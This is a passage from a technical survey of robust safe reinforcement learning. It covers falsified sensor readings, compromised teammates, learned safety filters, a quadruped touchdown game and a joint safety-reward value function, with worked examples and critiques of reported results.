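where $\epsilon$ is the largest change to the reading, $L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the reading, and $C$ is the highest cost of a step. The number $p_s$ is the highest probability that some action leads straight to an unsafe state. Liu and colleagues conclude that a policy should respond smoothly and keep its distance from danger. The formula supports the first piece of advice much more than the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C = 1$, the bracket lies between 99 and 100 whatever the distance.

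A policy that uses the whole safe region tends to respond sharply to small changes in position. For the braking cart at speed 1, the point where it must brake fully is only 0.02 of track from the point where it may still accelerate. A position reading that is wrong by 0.02 can turn full braking into full acceleration, a change four times as large as the strongest push the safe region allows for. Adding a small margin by treating the wall as slightly nearer than measured would protect the cart against position errors up to the size of the margin, but would give up a thin strip of the safe region.

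In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) study false readings in simulated driving. They argue that zero-sum training gives the attacker the wrong goal, because a driver cares about speed as well as safety, while a realistic attacker wants a collision. In their game, the attacker earns reward only for collisions and can falsify only a limited number of readings. The driver learns from a balanced mixture of normal and attacked steps, and a constraint limits how much false readings may change its actions. Its collision rate under attack was 3.67 per cent, 46.1 per cent lower than with earlier methods.

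DRAC already separates the two goals, since its safety adversary ignores reward. The limit on the number of attacks matters more. A safe region that withstands a push at every step also withstands occasional pushes, but it may be smaller than necessary. At $x = 1$ and $v = 1.2$, the braking cart cannot stop in time against an unlimited push. If the adversary can push for only 100 simulator steps, the cart needs a distance of at most 0.99 to stop, which leaves it just short of the wall. Planning for rare attacks can leave the machine more freedom, if the attacks are in fact rare.

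### Compromised teammates

When several controllers share a task, an attacker may reach only some of them. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, falsified the readings of a few randomly chosen controllers in a team. The others still received correct readings and could partly compensate.

On a robot-hand task with six controllers, they attacked teams trained by four existing safe learning methods. The results below are for three compromised controllers and, for each team, the attack that did the most damage without reducing the average reward.

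| Training method | Reward before | Reward under attack | Safety cost before | Safety cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526.3 | 537.6 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 618.7 | 626.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 632.9 | 634.9 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 542.7 | 586.4 | 26.9 | 50.1 |

The reward rose slightly in every row while the safety cost went up, as in the work on single controllers. Random noise of the same size left the MAPPO-Lag team's safety cost at zero, so a test with random sensor errors would not have revealed the weakness.

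Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the extra cost of a single attacked step that grows with the square of the number of compromised members. Going from one to three compromised members would multiply this bound by nine, but in the experiments it multiplied the extra cost over a whole episode by between 1.6 and 3.2 under the attack aimed directly at safety cost. The bound is therefore a poor guide to the typical rate of growth. The attacker also knew the team's policies and critics, so these results are more a worst-case audit than a forecast. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing predicted with observed safety costs and training teams on falsified readings as defences, but they tested neither.

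All four teams had learned to respect expected-cost limits, so the experiments do not show how a team trained like DRAC would fare. In principle, DRAC's model can treat a compromised teammate as a disturbance, with a bound large enough to cover every action that teammate can take. The rest of the team may be unable to withstand a disturbance that large. If two equally strong motors drive the braking cart and an attacker controls one of them, the other can only cancel its push, so the safe region shrinks to zero area.

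## Safety filters: learning safety first and the task second

DRAC trains its safety and task networks together and combines them with a learned weight, so reward can outweigh safety wherever the weight is too low. A *safety filter* needs no such weight. The designer first solves the safety game without reward, then trains a task policy that pursues only reward. During both task training and deployment, a rule between the task policy and the machine passes admissible actions through and replaces all others.

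The simplest rule is a switch. If the task policy proposes $u_{\text{task}}$, the machine carries out

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}} & \text{if } \min_a Q_h(x,u_{\text{task}},a) \ge 0,\\ \pi_h(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_h$ is the safety policy, also called the fallback. On the three-state track, the switch turns every "fast" into "slow". The task policy doesn't have to learn what is dangerous, but the switch is only as good as $Q_h$ and $\pi_h$.

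### A leaderboard of attackers

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) learns both from simulated matches. As in SAC-RIS, a critic, a controller and an attacker learn from the discounted safety recursion, but two changes make the attacker stronger. The critic and the attacker update several times for each controller update, so the attacker has time to adapt to the current controller. The controller also trains against attackers from earlier in training, not just the latest one.

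ISAACS stores these old attackers on one leaderboard and old controllers on another. At the start of each episode, it draws an attacker from the list, favoring those that win more often. Periodically, it adds the current controller and attacker, plays them against the stored opponents, and drops the policy with the lowest win rate from any list that is too long. The matching game shows why keeping old opponents helps. A player that trains only against the latest opponent learns to play left when the opponent plays left. The opponent then switches to right, the player follows, and this can repeat forever. If both opponents stay in the pool, the player can't do well against both by always playing the same side.

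Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated car, with five state variables, that has to pass obstacles on a straight road. This problem is small enough to solve on a grid of 91 million points. Compared with the grid solution, the critic had a false-safe rate of 1.4 per cent and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4 per cent. The learned controller failed against the exact worst disturbance from 10.4 per cent of the truly safe states. The learned attacker missed 12 per cent of the states from which the exact attacker could make the learned controller fail.

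### Weak controllers and weak attackers

A filter can test a proposed action by simulating it, switching to the fallback, and checking whether the machine stays safe against the learned attacker. The test is too strict if the fallback is weak, because the fallback will fail after some actions that were safe, and too lenient if the attacker is weak. Suppose the braking cart is at $x = 1$ with $v = 1.2$, and the simulated attacker has learned to push with only 0.2. Full braking then stops the cart 0.1 short of the wall, so the state looks safe, but a real push of 0.5 would make it hit the wall.

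Hsu and colleagues therefore use the learned controller in their filter but not the learned attacker. The filter simulates the proposed action followed by a run of the fallback, with no disturbance. It then computes every state that any allowed disturbance could push the car into while a feedback rule steers it back toward the simulated path. If all these states are free of collisions and the controls stay within their limits, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise the car follows the last plan that passed the test.

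This guarantee holds no matter how poorly the networks are trained, although a bad controller will pass fewer tests. It lasts for the length of the simulated plan, and each new plan that passes the test extends it. A permanent guarantee requires the plan to end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system forever.

Hsu and colleagues compared the filters from 395 starting states where the learned controller could survive the exact worst disturbance but the task policy could not. Switching on the sign of the critic kept the car safe in 94 per cent of runs, and simulating against the learned attacker kept it safe in 99 per cent. The robust check reached 100 per cent when it looked 50 steps ahead. Requiring the critic's value to exceed 0.05 instead of 0 also reached 100 per cent, but this threshold had to be tuned by hand and gave no guarantee.

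The robust check needs the machine's equations of motion, which are hard to use for a walking robot with 36 state variables. *Gameplay Filters* (2024) instead simulates matches against a learned attacker and blocks actions that lead to failure. The filter worked on two physical quadrupeds under strong tugs and on terrain that the simulator did not include. It can still allow unsafe actions if the learned attacker is weak.

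### What MAGICS proves

Keeping a pool of opponents does not guarantee that training settles. A game with two numbers shows how much the learning speeds matter. The controller picks $\theta$ to raise

$$J = \theta^2 + 2\theta\psi + \tfrac12\psi^2,$$

and the attacker picks $\psi$ to lower it. The attacker's best reply is $\psi = -2\theta$, which leaves $J = -\theta^2$, so the controller should pick 0. Suppose both sides adjust their numbers by small gradient steps. If they learn equally fast, the numbers spiral away from zero, because the controller keeps gaining from the $\theta^2$ term before the attacker has caught up. If the attacker learns more than twice as fast, they spiral in to zero.

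In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of result to three networks. The critic learns slowest, the controller faster and the attacker fastest. The critic's updates also account for how a change in its estimates will affect the two policies. Wang and colleagues prove that the weights converge to an equilibrium with probability one if training starts close enough to it and the attacker learns sufficiently faster than the controller.

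The theorem does not give a practical way to tell whether a starting point is close enough. Convergence also does not prove that the machine is safe, because the equilibrium is only local. No small change to the attacker's weights strengthens the attack, but a completely different attack might be stronger.

In tests on a simulated pendulum, each trained controller played each trained attacker. With advantage actor-critic, an older learning algorithm, the MAGICS controller won between 67 and 79 per cent of games, compared with 53 to 60 per cent for standard training. With soft actor-critic, the algorithm ISAACS uses, MAGICS led standard training by only 0.5 to 5 percentage points.

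Wang and colleagues also used MAGICS and ISAACS to train fallbacks for a physical quadruped, with simulated tugs of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS robot withstood 25 seconds of tugging by a person that peaked above 120 newtons, while the ISAACS robot failed under a lower peak. This comparison is only suggestive, because a person cannot repeat the same tugs.

### Braking late or easing off early

A switch does nothing until the last moment and then applies the full fallback action. The robust Q-function barrier filter, which Oh and colleagues introduced in April 2026, intervenes earlier and more gently. It picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps enough of the safety value:

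$$\min_u \; \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \min_a Q_h(x,u,a) \ge \beta\big(V_h(x)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ is increasing, with $\beta(0) = 0$ and $\beta(r) \le r$. If $\beta(r) = 0.9r$, for example, no step may use up more than a tenth of the remaining safety value, whatever the disturbance.

Suppose the task policy outputs full acceleration while the braking cart moves at speed 1. At this speed, the safety value near the wall is the distance to the wall minus the distance needed to stop against the worst push. An action $u$ can reduce this value by about $0.01(1+u)$ in one step.

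| Spare track | Action under the switch | Action under the barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | −1 | −0.9 |

If nothing pushes the cart, a step of full braking adds about 0.005 to the spare track. The switch soon lets the task policy accelerate again, so the cart jerks between its two extreme actions, a behavior engineers call chattering.

With exact safety values, both filters protect the whole safe region. The fallback action always keeps the safety value at or above $V_h(x)$, and hence at or above $\beta(V_h(x))$, so the barrier filter always has an action to choose. The next state also has a non-negative safety value, so the same argument applies at every later step. Older barrier filters usually needed explicit equations of motion and often protected only part of the region. This barrier filter needs only $Q_h$ and $V_h$, which neural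 networks can learn from a simulator.

Searching for the worst disturbance at every step would take too long, so Oh and colleagues train a network to supply it. Unlike DRAC's safety adversary, this network takes the proposed action as an input. They train it against controllers saved from several training runs. Their guarantee for the neural version holds only for disturbance policies close to the learned one, and only if the learned one is the worst among them.

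Oh and colleagues tested the filters on a simulated quadruped with 36 state variables, which had to walk forward under pushes of up to 50 newtons. A run failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100 per cent of runs with the barrier filter, 38 per cent with the switch and 16 per cent with no filter. The switch often kept the robot from making much progress. They attribute the switch's low safety rate to errors in the networks, which matter more when a filter intervenes only at the last moment.

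Even if the true failure rate were nearly 6 per cent, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in 50 trials. The attacker in the test was also the network that the barrier filter uses to predict the worst push, so the filter faced the same attack it predicted.

### Why a perfect filter costs no return

Engineers often assume that a filter must reduce performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect one does not. Their model has a single controller and random transitions. The safe region $\mathcal{R}$ contains the states from which some policy avoids failure with probability one, and an action is admissible if every possible next state is also in $\mathcal{R}$. A filter $\phi(x,u)$ is *perfect* if it meets two conditions in every state of the region:

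1. Its output is always admissible.
2. It leaves every admissible action unchanged.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. When a policy proposes $u$, it receives the reward $r(x,\phi(x,u))$, and the machine moves as if the policy had chosen $\phi(x,u)$. Training in this filtered environment never leaves the safe region, whatever the policy proposes. Algorithms that converge on ordinary decision problems also converge here, under the same technical conditions. If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then running it through the same filter in the original environment gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

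To prove this last claim, Oh and colleagues compare two Bellman equations. In the filtered environment,

$$V(x) = \max_{u}\big\{r(x,\phi(x,u)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]\big\}.$$

The first condition ensures that $\phi(x,u)$ is always admissible, and the second ensures that every admissible action equals $\phi(x,u)$ for some $u$. Maximizing over all $u$ therefore gives the same maximum as the original problem restricted to admissible actions. Both equations are contractions with a single solution, so the best returns are equal.

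The same argument applies to the induced game of Li and colleagues. The filter replaces each inadmissible row of the payoff table with a copy of an admissible row, and duplicate rows do not change a game's value.

On the three-state track, the filter makes "fast" and "slow" have the same effect in state S, so a policy that always proposes "fast" is optimal with the filter. Without the filter, two pushes can put the car in the field under this policy, so the filter has to stay on after training.

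The theorem compares the filtered policy only with other policies that never fail. When pushes come at random in 1 per cent of steps, the car gets a return of about 50 instead of almost 100 even with a perfect filter, because the safety limit itself reduces the return by that much.

### What "perfect" demands

A perfect filter needs the exact safe region, which must not be empty, and every training episode must start inside it. The dynamics and the filter must also stay the same over time. The machine can fail if the filter is too permissive, while a filter that is too strict may rule out the best safe policy. For example, a filter built for pushes of 0.9 keeps the braking cart safe against pushes of 0.5 but caps its speed at 0.89, even though the true safe region allows speeds up to 2.

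The barrier filter is not perfect either, because it can change admissible actions even when the safety values are exact. With 0.05 of spare track, for example, it changes full acceleration to −0.5, although full acceleration is admissible for one more step. The theorem therefore covers an exact switch but not this smoother filter, which did much better with neural networks.

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulated car with two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling fast inside a square wall. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by the fallback, and passed the action only if the car could stop within 100 steps. It had no violations during task training in any of five runs per task. The other filter, a switch based on a learned critic, had some violations, but fewer than either of two baselines without filters. Both filtered policies matched or exceeded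 the baselines' returns.

The count of zero violations covers only the second stage. The safety policy had already trained for two million steps, while the task policies in the main comparison trained for 100,000 to 150,000. The zero count also depended on the car being safe once it has stopped, which is not true of every machine. On the circling task, the policy trained with the simulating filter earned more reward than the unfiltered baselines. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning by removing unproductive exploration.

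*FAITH* (2026) drops the strict order of the two stages. The safety critic, fallback and filter keep learning from stored experience while the task policy trains through the current filter. The stored data retain early failures and near misses, so the critic doesn't forget them as the task policy becomes safer. As in the two-stage method, the task reward contains no safety term. The filter is still approximate, and according to the paper, the theoretical result does not guarantee that the deployed controller is safe.

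### A game that a robot loses by falling over

Filtering is harder when the disturbance is another robot with its own task. *Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, studies a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3.0 metre field. They start at opposite ends, and the first to reach the opponent's touchdown line wins. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

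The model is a *safety-critical Markov game*. Each player has a solo margin, which measures how far it is from falling or leaving the field, and a coupled margin, which measures its distance from the opponent. Its total margin is the smaller of the two, and play ends when either player's total margin becomes negative. In a collision, both players' total margins are negative, so the game needs a rule for *fault attribution*. Here, the robot that was moving faster towards the other is at fault and loses. The rule must always produce exactly one loser, which makes the game zero-sum.

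Exploitability is the gap between the game's value and a policy's worst-case payoff, so an equilibrium policy has an exploitability of zero. The touchdown game is symmetric, so its value is zero from a symmetric start. If wins count as 1 and losses as −1, a policy that loses 60 per cent of games to its strongest opponent and wins the rest has an exploitability of 0.2.

If each player has a perfect filter and the two policies are in equilibrium in the filtered game, then the filtered policies are also in equilibrium in the original game when both players must play safely. Otherwise, one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. That player could propose the same policy's actions in the filtered game, and its filter would leave them unchanged. The switch would then improve its result there too, which contradicts the equilibrium.

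### Nine methods on the touchdown field

The paper's method, S2C, trains the safety critic and fallback with MAGICS against a worst-case opponent. It then trains the task policies with a barrier filter in place, partly against earlier versions of themselves, and uses the same filter in the matches.

The comparison included four existing approaches. One ended the episode at a violation, one penalised violations in the reward, and two limited expected cost, either through constrained policy optimisation (CPO) or with a Lagrange multiplier. Each was also tested with S2C's filter added only after training. Each method had five training runs, and each pairing played 3,900 games. In a second game, one robot had to attack and the other had to defend until time ran out.

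| Method | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| with added filter | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| with added filter | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
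| with added filter | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| with added filter | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

In the symmetric game, S2C had an Elo rating of 139, on the scale used in chess, and the runner-up had 37, so S2C would be expected to score about 64 per cent against it. S2C's strongest opponent in the pool had a net win rate of 0.11 against it, while the baselines' strongest opponents had net win rates of 0.54 to 0.75 against them.

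Adding the filter made every baseline safer in the symmetric game and changed no baseline's win rate by more than 7.4 percentage points. In the attack-and-defence game, it cut the early-termination policy's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent without making the policy safer. Policies trained without the filter kept choosing actions that the filter had to override. Because the filtered baselines used the same filter in the matches, this comparison is good evidence for training the task policy with the filter in place.

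The unfiltered baselines broke a limit in 16 to 35 per cent of their symmetric games, so some of S2C's wins came from an opponent's disqualification. Even with its filter, S2C broke a limit in 10 per cent of its own, though this figure counts every collision, including those the opponent caused.

A physical robot then played attack and defence against a person, with ten trials per role for S2C and each unfiltered baseline. In attack, S2C scored in seven trials and stayed safe in eight, while the early-termination policy, the best of the baselines, scored in five and stayed safe in six. In defence, S2C succeeded in seven trials and stayed safe in nine, compared with six and eight for early termination. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. S2C's lead over CPO was much larger. CPO broke a limit in every attack, and it defended safely only by crossing the field without contesting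 the attacker.

### Opponents that do not play safely

The equilibrium theorem assumes that the opponent also plays safely. A small game shows what can happen if it doesn't. An attacker can go around the defender or dart through a gap, and the defender can give way or step in. The table gives the defender's payoff.

| | Attacker goes round | Attacker darts |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender gives way** | 0 | −1 |
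| **Defender steps in** | −1 | 1 |

If the attacker darts and the defender steps in, they collide, and the attacker loses because it was moving faster. Both actions are inadmissible because each player's safe region excludes every collision, whoever is at fault. With perfect filters, the attacker always goes around, the defender always gives way, and neither can gain by switching to another safe policy.

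An unfiltered attacker can win by darting every time, because the filtered defender never steps in. This gives the filtered defender a worst-case payoff of −1, whereas an unfiltered defender could guarantee an average of −1/3 by stepping in a third of the time. The filtered defender's exploitability is therefore 2/3 in the full game, even though it is zero among safe players.

None of S2C's tournament opponents, which included unfiltered policies, exploited it nearly this badly, but they had not trained specifically to beat the finished S2C policy. Its measured exploitability of 0.11 is best read as a lower estimate. Freezing S2C and training new attackers against it, as Wu and colleagues did with RACER, would give a better one. The S2C paper leaves open how imperfect filters and task policies affect its guarantee.

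### Can a robot avoid an opponent that wants to collide?

The theorem applies only when the game starts inside both players' safe regions, and the paper does not show that these regions contain any states. A robot's safe region includes only states from which it can avoid all collisions forever, whatever its opponent does. Here the opponent is an identical robot rather than a small disturbance, and the braking cart's safe region had already shrunk to zero area when the push was as strong as the brakes.

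Suppose two equally fast robots can turn instantly on a round field. The chaser starts at the centre and stays on the straight line between the centre and the other robot. It is on the inside of every turn, so it needs only part of its speed to stay on the line and can use the rest to close in. The other robot can keep its distance only by running straight for the edge, where it must turn. Because the robots have width, they collide in finite time, so no state on this field is safe against a chaser that pursues regardless of whether it loses.

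Real quadrupeds cannot turn instantly, and the touchdown field is rectangular, so a robot might be able to dodge forever. The experiments cannot show whether it can, because a discounted safety critic can rate a state as safe if the collision is far enough in the future. A learned filter may therefore let robots play even where the true safe region is empty.

One remedy is to count a collision as a failure only for the robot at fault. A robot that can stop would then usually count as safe, because an opponent that runs into a stationary robot is at fault. The equilibrium proof would still work, and the defender in the small game could step in. But this definition would allow collisions that damage the robot or injure a person, as long as the other side was at fault. Ruling out those collisions requires a robot that can outmanoeuvre its opponent, or a justified limit on what the opponent will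 do.

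## A joint value function for safety and reward

A designer who uses a safety filter trains a safety critic, then a task policy, and keeps the filter running while the machine operates. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Rao, Jayanth and colleagues proposed merging these stages by training one policy on a single *joint value*, in which the safety value caps future reward. The safety value describes that same policy, so the designer needs no filter before, during or after training.

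### A ceiling on future reward

The joint value puts the sum of rewards and the worst-case margin into one recursion:

$$Q(x,u,a) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\, K h(x)\} + \gamma \min\big\{\, r + \mathbb{E}[V(x')],\;\; Y(x,u,a) \,\big\},$$

where $V(x') = \max_{u'} \min_{a'} Q(x',u',a')$. The reward $r$ must not be negative. The number $K$ is a scale that the designer chooses to make margins comparable with rewards. The safety critic $Y$ gives the discounted safety value, also multiplied by $K$, of taking action $u$ under disturbance $a$ and following the joint policy afterwards.

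One can again read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the run ends at the current step. If it ends, the controller receives the smaller of the reward and the scaled margin. If it continues, the controller receives the smaller of the safety value and the sum of the current reward and the future joint value. Where the machine is safe enough, neither the margin nor the safety value lowers these amounts, and the two terms add up to $r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(x')]$, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. The adversary sees the control action before choosing its own, so the controller has no reason to randomise.

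On the three-state track with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K = 110$, the field has a margin of −1, so its joint value is −110 regardless of its reward. A push at the edge gives $1 + 0.9\min\{10 - 110,\, -96.8\} = -89$. Going fast in the middle of the track and being pushed gives $1 + 0.9\min\{10 - 89,\, -76.1\} = -70.1$. Going slow there gives $0.3 + 0.9\min\{3 + 30,\, 110\} = 30$, the same as its ordinary worst-case reward. Since 30 is higher than −70.1, the controller goes slow.

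When the field gave a reward of 12 per step, an adversary that only lowered reward had no reason to push the car into it. The field's joint value is still −110, so an adversary that lowers the joint value does push the car into it. This method needs only one adversary, while DRAC needs separate ones for reward and safety.

### When to stop counting reward

Rao and colleagues show that the joint policy maximises

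$$\inf_{\tau}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^\tau\big((1-\gamma)\min\{r_\tau, K h(x_\tau)\} + \gamma\, Y_\tau\big)\Big].$$

Choosing the time $\tau$ is an optimal stopping problem, like that of a safety inspector who watches the run and may stop it at any step. When the inspector stops it, the controller keeps the reward it has earned so far, and the safety value replaces everything it would have earned later. The inspector picks the step that makes the total lowest.

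For the slow car, stopping at once would give a total of 99.3, so the inspector lets it run and it earns 30. For the fast car, the inspector gets the lowest total by stopping it when it reaches the field, which gives $10 + 9 - 0.81 \times 110 = -70.1$, as before. A policy therefore keeps its full reward only if its safety value is never lower than the reward still to come.

### Why the safety critic must learn faster

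The safety critic depends on the joint policy, which depends on the joint value, which in turn depends on the safety critic. The update for $Y$ is a contraction when the policy is fixed, and the update for $Q$ is a contraction when $Y$ is fixed. The combined update may not be a contraction, because a tiny change in $Q$ can change which action is best and make the correct safety value jump.

Suppose the policy on the track currently goes fast. Going slow once and then fast has a safety value of about −0.52, so the ceiling on "slow" is about −57.5. When the policy switches to "slow", this ceiling should rise to 110, but if the critic lags, the only safe action still looks like a crash. A lag is more dangerous when the policy changes from cautious to reckless, because the critic's values still reflect the cautious policy and give the reckless one a high ceiling.

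Rao and colleagues therefore let the two critics learn at different speeds. The joint critic's step size must shrink fast enough that its ratio to the safety critic's step size goes to zero. With step sizes of $1/n$ and $1/n^{0.6}$ at update $n$, for example, the safety critic moves 100 times as far as the joint critic for the same error after 100,000 updates. By then the policy changes so slowly that the safety critic can finish evaluating it before it changes again. When two actions tie in joint value but differ in safety value, the safety critic has no single target, so the proof tracks a set of possible values.

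Evaluating the current policy also affects which states look safe during training. In one test, a cart balancing a pole earned reward for moving right and had to stay within 0.8 metres of the centre. Its learned safe region first grew towards the right-hand limit, where the reward was, and later approached the maximal region.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Rao and colleagues prove that, when the sets of states, controls and disturbances are finite, learning converges with probability one to a joint value function. Its policy uses only admissible actions and earns the highest worst-case reward of all policies that do so. This policy solves Li and colleagues' induced game when the adversary moves second. The theorem covers only states inside the safe region.

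It also requires that learning come close to a *safe configuration*, a joint value that is at least zero for every admissible action under every disturbance, and at most $-\kappa$ for every inadmissible action under some disturbance that can push the machine out of the region. Here $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and "close" means an error below $\kappa/2$ in each entry. Once learning is this close, the distance to the safe configurations shrinks exponentially.

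This requirement is strong because, if every error is below $\kappa/2$, the worst-case value of each admissible action is above $-\kappa/2$ and that of each inadmissible action is below it. The policy that picks the highest value therefore already uses only admissible actions throughout the safe region. So the theorem shows that a safe policy stays safe while its reward improves. It does not show that an untrained policy will become safe; the evidence for that comes from the experiments. It also does not guarantee safe exploration. Rao and colleagues note that avoiding violations throughout training would need a safe start and a separate exploration mechanism.

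The proof also assumes that, at a scale of $K = 1$, the safety critic's value for each inadmissible action under the chosen disturbance is at most $-\sigma$ for some positive $\sigma$. It derives the matching bound for admissible actions, because these lead only to states inside the region, where the bound already holds. It cannot derive the bound for inadmissible actions, because these lead to states about which it assumes nothing.

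An inadmissible action can still collect up to $(1-\gamma)R$ from the first term of the recursion, where $R$ is the highest reward for a step. The scaled safety value has to outweigh this, which requires

$$K \ge \frac{(1-\gamma)R + \kappa}{\gamma\,\sigma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R = 1$ and $\kappa = \sigma = 0.1$, a scale of 1.12 is enough, but earning the best safe reward requires a much larger scale.

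### How large the scale must be

A low ceiling can penalise a safe policy. To prevent this, the scaled safety value must exceed the largest possible sum of current and future reward, $R + R/(1-\gamma)$, in every safe state. If $\delta$ is the smallest unscaled safety value that a policy from a safe configuration can have anywhere in the region, the theorem requires

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{(2-\gamma)R}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}.$$

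With $\gamma = 0.99$, a maximum reward of 1 and a smallest safe margin of 0.1, the highest possible sum is $1 + 100 = 101$. The ceiling $0.1K$ must be at least 101, so $K$ must be at least 1,010.

Suppose a machine can settle in one of two places. Near the edge of its safe region it earns 1 per step with a margin of 0.1, and in the middle it earns 0.3 per step with a margin of 0.6. The ordinary value is 100 at the edge and 30 in the middle. With $K = 200$, the ceiling at the edge is 20 and the joint value there is 19.8, so the machine stays in the middle and gets 70 less in ordinary value. When $K$ is above about 303, it chooses the edge. The formula gives $K = 1{,}010$, which is large enough for every problem with these three numbers but often larger than a particular problem needs.

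As $\delta$ goes to zero, the required scale goes to infinity. This is normal for a machine with continuous states. The braking cart's safe region extends to the wall, where a stationary cart is safe with a margin of zero, so no finite $K$ satisfies the formula. On a grid, $\delta$ may be positive, but it usually shrinks as the grid gets finer.

A second result by Rao and colleagues bounds the loss of reward when the scale is too small. The loss is at most what a controller would lose by keeping its safety value above $(2-\gamma)R/((1-\gamma)K)$. In the example with $R = 1$, this buffer is 0.05 for $K = 2{,}020$ and 0.01 for $K = 10{,}100$. However, the result assumes that some policy can keep the buffer from every state in the safe region. The braking cart again has no such policy, because a cart that starts at the wall has no buffer. The guarantee would have to cover only starts some distance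 inside the region.

When the scale is large, the critics must represent failures valued at −1,000 or lower alongside differences in reward of perhaps 1, so a small relative error in a network can be larger than those differences. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a heavily scaled margin can make training unstable, and recommend setting $K$ as high as is practical.

### Random dynamics and averaged margins

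The safety critic follows the discounted recursion from earlier, except that it averages over random next states:

$$Y(x,u,a) = (1-\gamma)K h(x) + \gamma \min\big\{K h(x),\; \mathbb{E}[Y(x',u',a')]\big\},$$

where the joint policy chooses $u'$ and $a'$. The average reintroduces the weakness of expected-cost limits. If an action leads to a safety value of −1 with probability 10 per cent and +1 otherwise, the average is $0.9 - 0.1 = +0.8$. The action looks comfortably safe although it fails in one run out of ten. Raising $K$ multiplies the 0.8 and leaves its sign unchanged.

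The other half of the joint recursion gives some protection, because failure also lowers the future joint value. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K = 1{,}010$, suppose that success earns a reward of 1 per step forever and failure is permanent. If the chance of failure is 10 per cent, the expected future value is $0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1{,}010 = -11$, so the controller would choose a safe alternative worth 50. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected value is 88.9, and the controller takes the risk. The scale $K$ then works like a finite penalty on expected violations. A larger $K$ deters smaller risks, but for any finite $K$ the controller will still accept a small enough risk.

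The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the safety critic assigns every inadmissible action a value below zero. Both gambles are inadmissible, but the critic assigns them values above zero, so the theorem does not cover such machines. With outcomes of +1 and −1, the assumption can hold only if every inadmissible action fails more than half the time.

Deterministic machines can also violate the assumption, because the discount hides distant failures. In the earlier example, it hid those 41 or more steps away. In Gymnasium's *Hopper*, a simulated one-legged robot, each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so 41 steps take about a third of a second.

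If the noise is bounded, replacing the average with the worst possible next state would restore the strict limit on random outcomes. Xiong and colleagues do this for a fixed number of steps.

### JointSAC on eleven tasks

*JointSAC*, the neural version, builds on ISAACS and soft actor-critic. Rao and colleagues tested it on 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary pushes the robot's torso. In three of them, safety means not falling over. The other eight are Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* tasks, where a robot must move as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. They compared JointSAC with a safety filter, two Lagrangian methods with a cost budget of zero, and PCPO, which corrects each policy update to bring its expected cost back within the budget. They trained each method five times and tested each run on 300 episodes.

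The table gives average reward and cost for five of the tasks. Each step in violation costs 1.

| Task | JointSAC: reward | JointSAC: cost | Filter: reward | Filter: cost | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 | 0.03 | 1,170 | 0 | 1,074 | 0.97 |
| Walker2d | 2,870 | 0 | 973 | 0 | 3,963 | 0.25 |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 506 | 0.60 |
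| HalfCheetah with speed limit (v0) | 1,783 | 0 | 986 | 0.01 | 2,214 | 152.87 |
| Walker2d with speed limit (v0) | 1,842 | 0.01 | 547 | 0.35 | 1,583 | 1.56 |

JointSAC's highest mean cost on any task was 0.03, on Hopper. It earned the most reward on six of the 11 tasks. On the pendulum, two other methods without violations earned more reward, by less than one point. On the remaining four, including Walker2d, a Lagrangian method earned more reward but broke the limits.

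On Hopper, a fall normally ends the episode, so the average of 0.03 means about three falls per 100 episodes. The standard deviation across the five runs was 0.08, which is possible with such a low mean only if one run accounts for nearly all the falls. That policy fell in about one episode in six while the other four almost never did, so an engineer who trains a single policy would want to know how often it falls.

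Some choices in the set-up favour low costs. For each robot, Rao and colleagues used the largest $K$ that caused neither violations nor unstable training, from 200 for the pendulum to 1,200 for the walkers. They set the pushes at a challenging level, above which every algorithm had many violations. The results therefore compare the methods near the strongest attack they could handle, and a real machine may face stronger ones. The paper reports no test in which a new adversary trains against the finished policy.

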